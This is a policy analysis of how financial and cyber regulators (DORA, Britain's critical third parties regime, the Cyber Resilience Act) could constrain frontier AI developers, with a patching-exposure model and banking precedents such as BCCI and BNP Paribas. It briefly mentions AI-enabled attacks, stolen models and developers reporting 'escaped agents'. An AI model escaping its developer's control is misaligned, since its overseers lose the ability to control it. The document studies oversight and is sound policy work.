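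If the staff patch the systems in no particular order, the number still exposed falls steadily from 60 to zero over the 30 days. The bank's exposure is the total time that its systems stay open to attack, measured in system-days. For N systems, a patch cycle of T days and an exploit that arrives after a days, it equals N(T − a)²/2T. With an exploit that arrives after three hours, the exposure is about 893 system-days, and the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − e^(−0.893), or 59 per cent. If the attackers had needed 14 days to write their exploit, the exposure would have been 256 system-days and the chance of a break-in 23 per cent. A bank that finished patching within those 14 days would have been in no danger from this exploit, but almost no bank can finish within three hours.

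**Faster patching** need not require more staff. If the bank patches its 60 exposed systems first, they take three days instead of 30, and the other 540 are still finished by day 30. Exposure falls to 83 system-days and the chance of a break-in to 8 per cent. This supports the ECB's advice to begin with internet-facing systems. It also supports DORA's requirement to keep an inventory, because a bank has to know which systems are exposed.

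**Isolation** divides a network to limit what an intruder can reach. We assume that half of all break-ins to an undivided network go on to stop the payment system, compared with 5 per cent in a well-divided one. **Recovery** shortens the outage but does not prevent break-ins. We assume that restoring payments takes an unprepared bank five days and a bank with tested backups eight hours.

| What the bank does | Chance of a break-in | Chance that payments stop | Average outage per flaw |
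|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 30-day cycle | 59% | 36% | 43 hours |
| Patches exposed systems first | 8% | 4% | 5 hours |
| Divides its network | 59% | 4% | 5 hours |
| Prepares its recovery | 59% | 36% | 3 hours |
| All of these | 8% | 0.4% | 2 minutes |

The average outage, taken over many such flaws, is the chance that payments stop multiplied by the length of the outage. Any single flaw either stops the bank's payments for hours or days or does not stop them at all.

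The ranking of the measures depends on the numbers assumed, so a bank should use its own. With a daily break-in chance of 1 per cent, for example, a bank that patched its exposed systems first would still have a 56 per cent chance of a break-in. In real banks too, the measures multiply one another's effect and fail in different circumstances. A divided network can help against a flaw that attackers find before the software's maker does, when patching cannot. Good recovery looks best in the table only because the table counts hours of outage, and it does nothing for customers whose account details the intruder has copied.

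The WordPress emergency shows two ways defenders can gain time. The first is forced automatic updates, which WordPress turned on for the affected versions so that many site owners did not have to act. A bank could accept that for its public website, but it would be reckless to let an outside party change its payment system without a test. The second is a temporary safeguard, usually a firewall rule, that blocks the attack until the patch is installed. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the company gave its paying customers such a rule on 17 July, while users of its free version were due to receive it on 16 August. A small organisation that relied on the free rule and had not updated would have been open to attack for 30 days.

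Evidence that shielding works comes from an attack in April on cPanel, which web-hosting companies use to manage their servers. According to rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes*, a working exploit became public 27 hours after cPanel notified hosting companies of the flaw, and attacks then rose more than tenfold. Rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes week 1* records attempted attacks on servers that had defences in place before the exploit appeared, but none of the later, destructive stages. These are one observer's logs from one incident, and operators who act within a day probably do other things well too. Even so, the logs suggest that a defender who cannot patch within hours can still avoid the worst of the damage.

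### Does supervision get in the way of repairs?

Banks can reasonably complain that the people who answer a supervisor's questionnaire, prepare for an inspection and write an action plan are often the ones who would otherwise be patching servers. In the example above, if an inspection took up a quarter of the team's time, the staff would patch 15 systems a day instead of 20. Patching the exposed systems would then take four days instead of three, and exposure would rise from 83 to 113 system-days, an increase of more than a third. The ESRB itself lists regulatory obligations among the things that slow defenders down, while attackers have no such obligations.

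The ECB accepted part of this complaint. Buch moved the deadline for the annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to adjust inspections case by case. Banks might also get more time to carry out older recommendations, particularly those that had little to do with the new priorities but needed a lot of work from security staff. Banks still had to fix without delay any weaknesses that supervisors had already found in the priority areas, because old weaknesses become more dangerous as attacks get faster.

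The ECB was roughly right about which work could wait. Delaying a general questionnaire by five months doesn't make any bank less safe. An inspection that finds an unpatched server facing the internet saves the bank far more than it costs, and the November results suggest that many banks would not have fixed their systems unprompted. The action plans are harder to judge. They took up scarce staff time between July and October, which was worthwhile only if they led banks to put money and people into repairs that would not otherwise have happened. The ECB could find out by asking each bank how long it took to patch its exposed systems before the letter and how long it takes now.

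### Small firms, old systems and harms that no bank rule touches

The ECB's letter went only to the largest banks. Smaller ones answer mainly to national supervisors, and DORA lets firms apply its rules in proportion to their size and risk. This is sensible because a savings bank with 80 employees cannot run a security team around the clock. But an attacker's software costs the same whichever bank it targets, and much of the cost of defence does not fall with a bank's size. The ESRB fears that the weakest firms could endanger the rest because they are all connected. A regulator can reduce the problem by encouraging small banks to share a security service, though a flaw in that service would affect all of them at once.

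Old systems are also difficult because there may be no patch to install. The maker of a 25-year-old program may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Buch asked banks to replace such systems or surround them with extra protection. Replacing a bank's core software takes years, so for now extra protection is the realistic option for most banks. Newer software can also have flaws that older versions lack. Patchstack found that the WordPress flaws had entered the code only in recent versions and that sites running much older ones were unaffected. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will fully apply from December 2027, will require makers of software and hardware sold in the EU to deal with flaws throughout a product's life. This should leave banks with fewer abandoned programs.

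A resilience mandate also helps only when the danger comes through a regulated firm's computers. Someone using a model to help make a biological weapon would not need to break into a bank or a power station, so patching those systems would not stop them. A government could require hospitals to prepare for an outbreak and companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders, but those duties belong to health and biosecurity law, and a financial supervisor has no part in them. No regulator can order the public, who would be most at risk in an outbreak, to become resilient.

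## Can a regulator reach the developer through the firms that buy from it?

The banks and hospitals that a regulator supervises also buy from foreign technology companies. A regulator that cannot give orders to Microsoft or OpenAI can still set conditions on a local bank's purchases from them, and a supplier that wants the sale has to accept those conditions. Because the order goes to the bank, the regulator does not have to enforce anything abroad.

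Financial supervisors have developed this method furthest, since banks depend heavily on outside suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT). Suppliers caused a third of the ICT failures covered in the first annual report under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### How a supplier becomes critical under DORA

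DORA, a European Union regulation, lets EU authorities oversee some suppliers directly. Each bank lists all its ICT service contracts in a register and marks those that support critical or important functions, such as payments. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) used these registers to decide which suppliers were most critical to the financial system. They also consulted national supervisors and gave each supplier a chance to respond, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the ESA for securities markets.

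The ESAs must consider how badly a large failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor also counts. The supplier has six weeks to object after learning of the assessment, and oversight begins within a month of the final notice. One of the ESAs then becomes the supplier's "lead overseer". The supplier pays fees covering the full cost of oversight, so a foreign company bears an expense that a resilience mandate would leave to the banks.

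DORA also bars banks from using a critical supplier based outside the EU unless it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of being designated critical. The supplier can keep running its service from Virginia, but the overseer gains a local company to question and local assets against which a court can enforce a penalty.

### Which AI companies are on the list?

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to frontier models through their clouds, as well as IBM, Oracle and SAP. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

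Developers are probably absent from the ESAs' list because of how it is compiled. The registers list contracts that banks had already signed by 2025, when few banks relied on a language model for anything critical. Also, a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has its main contract with Amazon. The ESAs must update the list every year, so they can add a developer once enough banks depend on it.

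Google comes closest to being a frontier developer under direct oversight, because its parent group also develops the Gemini models. Under DORA, the ESAs consider the whole group's services when they decide whether a supplier is critical. But the company they listed as critical is Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and the overseer assesses the ICT risk that this company poses to financial firms, so it has little reason to examine a Gemini model that no bank uses.

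In July 2026 the ESAs reported that they had asked relevant suppliers how they were managing the new risks from frontier AI. The ESAs expect to include these risks in their 2027 examinations of suppliers.

### Inspections in Europe and abroad

Inside the EU, the lead overseer can demand documents, summon the supplier's representatives, enter its premises and seal its records. If the supplier still refuses to cooperate after at least 30 days, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A supplier with a turnover of €20 billion would pay up to about €550,000 a day, or €100 million over six months. The AI Act would let the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models with the same turnover up to six times that total.

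The overseer has far less power outside the EU. It may visit premises there only if it cannot do its job through the subsidiary or on European premises, and only if the visit relates directly to services for EU financial firms. The supplier must consent, and the overseer must notify the authority of the country concerned, which can stop the visit by objecting. Even then, the inspectors may only enter the premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who are willing to talk, and they may not seal anything or summon anyone.

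The American government can therefore keep European inspectors out of a data centre in Virginia. The overseer must then rely on the documents it already holds, but it can account for the missing information in its recommendations, so a supplier that blocks a visit may receive stricter ones. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports that when the list came out, risk managers at financial firms were unsure how much power EU regulators had over foreign technology companies.

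### From a recommendation to a suspension

After an inspection, the overseer recommends changes, for example to how quickly the supplier installs patches. It can also recommend that a supplier not sign a new subcontract with a company outside the EU if it concerns critical functions and poses a clear and serious risk to financial firms or financial stability. This could matter for AI because a cloud company that sells banks another developer's model may be using that developer as a subcontractor.

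The daily penalties apply to a supplier that obstructs the overseer, but not to one that rejects a recommendation. A supplier that refuses only has to explain why, and the overseer can publish its name if the explanation is inadequate. Any further pressure has to come through the banks.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Make recommendations after an inspection | Lead overseer | 3 months |
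| Agree to follow them, or explain why not | Supplier | 60 days |
| Deal with the risk after a warning from the supervisor | Bank | Up to 60 days |
| Order the bank to suspend the service or end the contract | Bank's supervisor | No fixed limit, but the bank must have time to adjust |

If everyone takes the full time allowed, an order to suspend comes about seven months after an inspection ends. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview and had version 5.1 by September. The procedure therefore suits a lasting weakness, such as slow patching, better than a fault in one model, because the developer may have replaced that model before the order arrives.

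DORA treats suspension as a last resort. The supervisor has to consider how serious the supplier's failings are and whether a suspension order would endanger the bank's operations. The supervisor can suspend only part of a service, so it could stop a bank from using one AI model without cutting the bank off from the cloud that also runs its payments.

### Britain's nine critical third parties

In Britain the finance ministry, HM Treasury, decides which suppliers are critical. It can act without a recommendation from the financial regulators, and it designates each supplier through public regulations (HM Treasury, 2024). The regime's rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle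 groups, took effect on 13 July 2026.

On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the British list either.

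British regulators have more direct power than the EU's lead overseers. Thomas explains in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that they can set enforceable requirements on the supplier itself, including resilience tests and incident reports. But Wraight notes that their oversight covers only specific systemic services, not a company's entire operations. The regulators could examine the cloud service that runs a bank's payments, but would struggle to justify asking about a model still in training.

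Three of the first four designated companies have their legal seat in Ireland or Luxembourg, so British regulators may need help from the EU. The two sides signed a cooperation memorandum in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

### Contract terms and public purchasing

DORA also reaches suppliers that nobody has designated, because it sets terms that a bank's contracts must contain. Every ICT contract must specify where the supplier will process data and require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's supervisor. It must also require the supplier to help after an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand.

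Contracts that support critical functions need stronger terms. The supplier must take part in the bank's simulated attacks and warn it of any development that could seriously affect the service. It must keep serving the bank for a transition period if the contract ends. The bank and its supervisor also get "unrestricted" rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A developer that signs such a contract agrees to audits in California that a foreign supervisor could not otherwise impose.

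These rights are weaker in practice than they sound. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report. A small savings bank has little bargaining power against OpenAI, although standard clauses drafted by public authorities would help. The transition period protects a bank when the supplier wants to leave, but not when the supplier's home government orders it to stop providing the service.

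Governments are also large customers, and as buyers they can ask for more than a supervisor can. DORA limits the overseer to risks to financial firms, while a ministry can make any lawful demand connected with what it buys. It could ask a developer to report escaped agents, or to let a national institute test new models before release. If the developer agreed, the ministry could enforce the contract without relying on the effects doctrine.

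How much a ministry can demand depends on the size of the sale. Suppose it buys licences for 200,000 civil servants at €20 a month each. The contract is worth €48 million a year, which is about a quarter of 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in €20 billion. The developer would probably promise prompt incident reports for that money, but might not open its unreleased models to outside testers. Ten such governments buying together would spend €480 million a year. The European Commission is exploring joint procurement to obtain access to models, but the same contracts could include safety conditions.

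### Making foreign software makers repair their products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with the software that attackers exploit, whichever AI model they use. Makers of software and hardware must design their products to be secure and handle vulnerabilities for as long as they support the products, normally at least five years. Companies outside the EU must comply if they want to sell there. European importers must check that they have, and national authorities can order a product off the market. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

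The Act's main duties apply from December 2027, but its reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026. These require a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours.

The most useful form of indirect authority against a Mythos-class model is probably to have banks press their software makers to repair flaws, because no attacker can exploit a repaired flaw, not even one who has stolen a model that its developer never sold. Banks outside Europe benefit too, since a software maker has no reason to limit a repair to its European customers.

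The Act still leaves large gaps. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the maker substantially changes them, and these include many of the old systems in banks and hospitals. Volunteers who publish free software without a commercial purpose are also exempt, although commercial products often contain their code. The Act generally doesn't cover services that customers use only over the internet, so it places few duties on a company that sells access to a model. Makers also cannot repair a flaw that only someone else's private model has found.

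### A developer whose models run inside hundreds of banks

Suppose an American developer sells a model to 300 European banks, which use it to check suspicious payments. The contracts appear in the banks' registers, and the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate the developer as critical. The lead overseer can then ask how the developer protects the model from theft, whether it keeps its experiments away from the computers that serve the banks, and how much notice it gives before withdrawing a version. The developer has good reason to cooperate, because a public dispute with the overseer could drive away customers outside Europe as well.

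Oversight under DORA gives banks a more reliable service and probably makes the model harder to steal, but the overseer has much less say over who else uses the model. If a criminal in a third country opens an account and uses the model to attack a hospital, the service to the banks still works as promised. DORA does mention the risk that a supplier "may pose to financial entities", and an overseer could argue that this includes attacks on banks by the supplier's other customers. However, most of what DORA requires the overseer to assess concerns the service that banks receive.

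Suspension is the strongest threat, but it would hurt the banks as well. If each of the 300 banks pays the developer €1 million a year, a three-month suspension would cost the developer €75 million in fees, less what it saves by not running the model. If each bank needed 50 extra people at €6,000 a month to check payments by hand, the banks would spend €270 million in total. The two losses would be equal only if each bank needed about 14 extra people.

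These figures are invented, but we can expect the same result in general because a bank normally buys a service that is worth more to it than the price. If it loses the service, it therefore loses more than the supplier loses in fees. DORA's criteria make the imbalance worse, because the ESAs look for suppliers that are hard to replace. The suppliers under the closest oversight are therefore the ones a supervisor would find hardest to justify suspending. If the banks also use the model to find flaws in their own software, a suspension would weaken their defences, as the American order did in June.

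A supervisor can make the threat more believable by preparing to carry it out. DORA already requires banks to keep tested exit plans for services that support critical functions, and to identify alternatives. Form3, one of the payment companies that Britain designated in November, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. A bank that did the same with two AI models could drop one much more easily, and the developer would know that.

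### A developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house

The developer might sell those 300 banks an older model and keep a far more capable one for its own research. The overseer could still inspect the service that the banks buy, but DORA limits inspections to systems that are used for that service or contribute to it, and the new model might not be one of them. If the developer used the new model to write code for the banks' service, or ran both on the same network, the overseer would have an argument for asking about it. The developer could prevent this by keeping the new model separate from the banks' service, which would also be good security.

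If the developer sells nothing in Europe, even that argument fails. No bank has a contract to register, so the ESAs cannot designate the developer and supervisors have nothing to suspend. Someone who stole the model could still use it against any of the 300 banks.

A regulator also cannot obtain a model for its banks by threatening not to buy when the developer is refusing to sell. In May, the ECB pressed banks to prepare for attacks using models like Mythos, but ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) pointed out that nothing in DORA entitled the banks to use Mythos themselves.

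A parliament could go further than DORA and let local firms buy from a developer only if the developer allowed a public institute to test its unreleased models. The developer would then have to decide whether sales in that country were worth the loss of secrecy. It would probably give up a small market, but the EU would be much harder to leave. If it did leave, European banks would have to replace its older model at short notice, and the institute would still be unable to test the new one in California.

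## What does financial regulation across borders teach?

Financial regulators have set conditions for foreign firms for half a century, because a bank that fails in one country can leave unpaid debts in many others. A firm's home supervisor is the authority in the country where it has its head office, and a host supervisor is the authority in any other country where it does business. DORA's oversight of technology suppliers grew out of this experience. Five older cases show what regulators obtained from foreign firms, and sometimes from foreign governments, and what the drawbacks were for the regulators.

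### Home and host supervisors, from Herstatt to BCCI

On 26 June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks that day, but it was still morning in New York, and they never received the dollars they were due there. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the main industrial countries had set up what is now the Basel Committee, a forum for bank supervisors. The committee's own history describes its 1975 "Concordat" as a first step towards closing the gaps between national supervisors.

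The Concordat divides supervision by type of foreign office. A branch is legally part of its parent bank, so the home supervisor is mainly responsible for its solvency, while the host checks that it has enough cash to pay what it owes. A subsidiary is a separate local company, and both supervisors watch its solvency. Under the revised text, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983), the home supervisor should also examine the bank's worldwide business as a whole, which is called consolidated supervision. A host that considers the home supervisor inadequate should discourage the bank from operating on its territory or, if it has the power, forbid it. These were recommendations that no country had to put into law.

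The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited the gaps that remained. It was registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran most of its business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the bank, explains how each authority could treat BCCI as another's responsibility. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because the companies registered there did no banking in the country. The Caymans, by the Senate's account, regulated none of the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England regarded BCCI as foreign. Two audit firms each saw only part of the accounts. In 1988 several European supervisors formed a "college" to coordinate their work on BCCI, and others joined later, but they did not uncover the full extent of the bank's fraud.

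In the spring of 1990, the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about heavy loan losses and evidence of fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI operating with money from Abu Dhabi, whose government and ruling family owned most of it, and kept the findings from BCCI's million depositors. It also withheld information that the Federal Reserve had requested about loans tied to BCCI's secret ownership of an American bank, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. With the Bank of England's encouragement, BCCI moved its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, and investigators later struggled to get the records back. Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991. The Senate report gives most of the credit to a Manhattan prosecutor, Robert Morgenthau, and little to the supervisors.

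After BCCI collapsed, a bank had to be well supervised at home before it could enter another country. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) turned parts of the Concordat into standards that its members expected each other to observe. A capable home authority must supervise every international bank as a whole and have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices. Both the home and host authorities must consent before the bank opens a new foreign office. If any of these standards is not met, the host may restrict the bank or keep it out.

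Congress had already put a similar test into American law in December 1991. A foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch, and the Federal Reserve can normally approve only a bank whose home authorities supervise it comprehensively on a consolidated basis. It can make an exception if those authorities are working towards such supervision, and it can close an existing branch if the home country is making no "demonstrable progress" towards it. The law therefore gave foreign banks that wanted a U.S. branch good reason to want better supervision at home.

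Supervisors still found it hard to get information across borders. *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), which the Basel Committee wrote with supervisors from offshore financial centres, lists bank secrecy and obstacles to foreign inspections among the main difficulties. It recommends that supervisors pass on customers' names only if the recipient has a specific supervisory purpose, keeps the information confidential and consults the sender before acting on it. It also says the host supervisor may stop a visit it believes has a purpose other than supervision. Supervisors from 140 countries endorsed the report's principles.

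Better cooperation did not remove the conflict of interest between home and host regulators. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that a home regulator answers to its own country's politicians and is likely to undervalue the harm its banks may cause abroad (Tarullo (2015), in *Shared Responsibility for the Regulation of International Banks*). In the 2007–09 financial crisis, some home regulators failed to see the risks their banks were taking overseas. American regulators had paid too little attention to foreign banks that used their US branches to borrow dollars and lend them elsewhere. When dollars became hard to borrow, the branches turned to the Federal Reserve for emergency loans. The United States has since required large foreign banks to hold capital in their American subsidiaries. This protects the host country, but the banks can no longer move that capital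 freely to where it is most useful.

### American swaps rules and their foreign equivalents

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. The American insurer AIG nearly failed in 2008 because of risks its London swaps business had taken, and American taxpayers had to rescue it. Congress addressed such risks in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act's swaps rules apply to activities abroad only if they have a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce, or if they evade the rules. This is a version of the effects doctrine, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, had to decide how far the rules reached abroad.

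The CFTC could enforce its view because foreign dealers wanted American customers. A dealer that does enough business with Americans must register with the CFTC and obey its rules. But in 2012 the CFTC proposed an interpretation so broad that one of its commissioners compared it to an "Intergalactic Commerce Clause". The finance ministers of Britain, France and Japan protested jointly with the European Commission, and regulators in Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore sent a separate letter. They feared that overlapping rules would split a global market into national ones.

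The CFTC published its guidance anyway in July 2013, but offered foreign dealers "substituted compliance", which let them follow comparable rules at home instead of American ones. That December it accepted a range of rules from Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland, including rules on disaster recovery, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CFTC Issues Cross-Border Substituted Compliance Determinations* (2014). Gensler, Chilton and Wetjen (2013), who formed the majority, explained in a joint statement that they had compared each foreign provision's aims with the CFTC's own. O'Malia (2013) dissented because he considered the underlying guidance legally unsound and the process flawed.

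By 2020 most large financial centres had adopted similar reforms. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, concluded that the agency no longer needed to be "the world's policeman for all swaps" (Tarbert (2020), in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap Rule*). The CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020) replaced much of the guidance with a binding rule. The rule concentrates on foreign activity whose losses could return to the United States, such as swaps guaranteed by an American parent company.

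In May 2026, the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* allowed certain dealers in France to meet American rules on capital and financial reporting by following EU law. In making such decisions, the CFTC considers whether the foreign rules achieve comparable outcomes and whether the home authority can supervise and enforce them. It may also consider whether that authority has agreed to cooperate. The foreign rules must legally bind the dealer, so following them voluntarily is not enough. The CFTC can still examine the dealer and, if it breaks the EU rules, penalise it for breaking the American ones. Goldman Sachs's Paris company waited 20 months for this order, although the CFTC had approved similar EU rules for other dealers in 2024.

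### London's clearing houses after Brexit

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a swap or similar contract and pays one if the other defaults. EU banks clear many of their contracts in London, which Brexit placed outside EU law. If a London clearing house failed, or if British authorities put British banks first in a crisis, the EU could suffer badly.

The EU had prepared for this in 2019 with EMIR 2.2, a reform of its derivatives law. Societe Generale's *EMIR* (2025) explains that before a foreign clearing house can serve EU banks, the European Commission must find its home country's rules equivalent, and then ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, must recognise the clearing house. ESMA also sorts clearing houses into tiers by their importance to the EU. It leaves Tier 1 mainly to the home supervisor. Tier 2 clearing houses must meet the EU's own core requirements, and ESMA can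 inspect and fine them. LME Clear is in Tier 1, while LCH and ICE Clear Europe are in Tier 2, according to FX News Group's *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs*.

EMIR 2.2 also allows the EU to refuse recognition for a service that is too important to leave abroad. The EU has never used this power against London, because its own banks would suffer. ESMA concluded in 2021 that cutting off the most important services would do more harm than good. The Commission first gave the London clearing houses permission until June 2022, then extended it to June 2025 and again to June 2028. A Commission spokesperson called the clearing houses vital to EU financial stability (The Paypers' *Brussels extends EU banks' access to UK clearing houses until 2028*), though the Commission also wants to reduce the EU's "overreliance" on them (EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited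 equivalence for UK central counterparties*). The securities industry had asked for permission without a time limit (PostTrade 360's *EU's extension of UK CCP equivalence to 2028 was appreciated mostly*, 2025).

The EU still gained a good deal. ESMA has direct powers over two foreign companies, and it renewed its information-sharing agreement with the Bank of England in March 2025 (A&O Shearman's *EU recognition of UK CCPs extended* (2025)). Britain had reason to cooperate because London's clearing houses earn money from EU customers.

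### Chinese audit files and American stock exchanges

Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. For years it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though they had clients whose shares traded in New York. Chinese authorities cited laws on state secrets, among other objections (DLA Piper (2022)).

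The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in 2020, required American regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government blocked inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies could have been delisted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022). In December 2021 the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, formally determined that China was obstructing it. The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022, and the PCAOB's staff tested it with inspections in Hong Kong from September to November (National Law Review). On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. Its chair said that this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB (2022)).

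The PCAOB had reason to flatter Congress, but the order of events supports its chair's claim that the Act secured access. Years of requests had failed, and Beijing granted access within two years of the Act. The listed companies could not grant access themselves, but the threat of delisting them worked because Beijing wanted them to be able to raise money in New York.

The Act put American investors at risk too, since a trading ban would have hurt anyone who held the shares. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The United States also has to keep up the pressure. The PCAOB reassesses its access every year (CCH), and in late December 2022 Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two.

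### BNP Paribas and access to dollars

Between 2004 and 2012 the French bank BNP Paribas processed billions of dollars in payments for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers who were under American sanctions (Justice Department, *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*). Dollar payments usually pass through banks in the United States, even when neither the payer nor the recipient is American. Prosecutors could therefore point to conduct in the United States rather than relying on effects alone.

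BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and a court ordered it to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine. It was the first financial institution to be convicted and sentenced for breaking American sanctions (Justice Department, *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). New York's financial regulator made the bank dismiss 13 employees and suspended some of its dollar clearing instead of taking away its licence (NZ Herald). The suspension lasted a year from January 2015 and covered selected offices and lines of business (Money Laundering Bulletin, *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches*). A total ban on dollar clearing would have hurt the bank far more than the fine, because customers worldwide expect a large bank to handle dollars. Even so, the deputy attorney general said when the Justice Department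 announced the plea that the bank's failure to cooperate fully had made it harder to charge the people responsible.

The EU already had a law against this kind of pressure. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions and bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. The statute covered sanctions on Cuba when BNP was making its payments, but it could not give a bank access to dollars. In 2018 the EU extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran, and many large European companies left Iran anyway. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of a German telephone company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. It held that judges should not reverse such a cancellation if doing so would cause the company disproportionate losses.

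Using the dollar this way also has a drawback for the United States, because each large penalty gives other countries another reason to build payment systems that avoid American banks.

### What can an AI developer not do without?

| Case | What the regulator could withhold | What it obtained | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign banks after BCCI | Permission to open a local office | Home supervision of whole banking groups | Home supervisors still put their own markets first |
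| American swaps rules | Business with American customers | Registration of foreign dealers, later reliance on comparable rules | Years of dispute with allies |
| London clearing houses | EU customers | Direct powers over two clearing houses | EU banks cannot easily leave London |
| Chinese audits | Share trading in the United States | Inspections in China and Hong Kong | Risk to American investors, and some companies left |
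| BNP Paribas | Dollar payments | A guilty plea and nearly $9 billion | Other countries gain a reason to avoid the dollar |

In each case the regulator could act on its own territory to withhold something a foreign firm badly wanted. American AI developers get most of their computing power, staff and capital at home, so a foreign regulator can mainly withhold access to customers. That is a weaker threat than cutting off a bank's access to dollars. A developer that leaves Belgium loses its Belgian customers, but a bank without dollars loses business everywhere, because it cannot handle, for example, a payment from a Brazilian importer to a Korean supplier.

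Keeping a foreign firm out also reduces risk less in AI than in banking. Much of the danger from a foreign bank comes from the deposits it takes and the money it borrows in the host country, so closing its branch there removes much of the risk. Closing an AI developer's local office doesn't make its model any less useful to criminals elsewhere.

However, developers may depend on foreign revenue more than this comparison implies. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Use is not the same as revenue, but a company that spends billions on training before it sells anything needs a large market to recover the money. Suppose a developer earns €20 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and keeps 60 per cent of each sale after paying to run the models. Leaving the EU would cost it €3 billion a year, while the cost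 of training its next model would stay the same. If outside testing of its unreleased models cost €30 million a year, the developer would prefer to leave only if it valued secrecy at almost €3 billion a year. A country with a hundredth of the EU's sales could threaten a loss of only €30 million a year, which is no more than the testing would cost, so the developer would have no financial reason to agree to it.

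The EU is also in a better position with AI than with clearing. Several companies sell comparable frontier models, so European customers could replace one developer more easily than EU banks could replace London's clearing houses. That advantage will shrink if customers build their systems around a single model, or if the American government restricts all American developers at once.

Stock market listings give foreign regulators less leverage. The 2020 Act succeeded because Chinese companies wanted American capital, and the United States could make a similar threat to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and is listed in New York. European regulators have no comparable leverage over Microsoft, Meta or Google's parent company, because their main listings are in the United States. Foreign investors in American developers can also ask for safety commitments before they invest. State-backed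 funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, but a fund that expects a profit may not want to push for anything that delays a release.

### Does AI have a home supervisor?

The United States could punish BNP without France's help because the payments went through New York. The other arrangements depended much more on the home authorities. Inspectors needed Beijing's consent to see Chinese audit files, and the CFTC relies on European supervisors to enforce the rules it accepts. The Bank of England delayed the BCCI investigation by eight months by withholding information.

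In early December 2026 no American authority had comparable responsibility for frontier AI. The Commerce Department's June order showed that the government had power over Anthropic. An export control lets officials block a transfer but gives them no general right to examine how a developer trains its models or protects their weights. Testing before release depends on the developers' agreement. A banking authority that could close a bank but had no right to see its books would fail the Basel Committee's 1992 standards.

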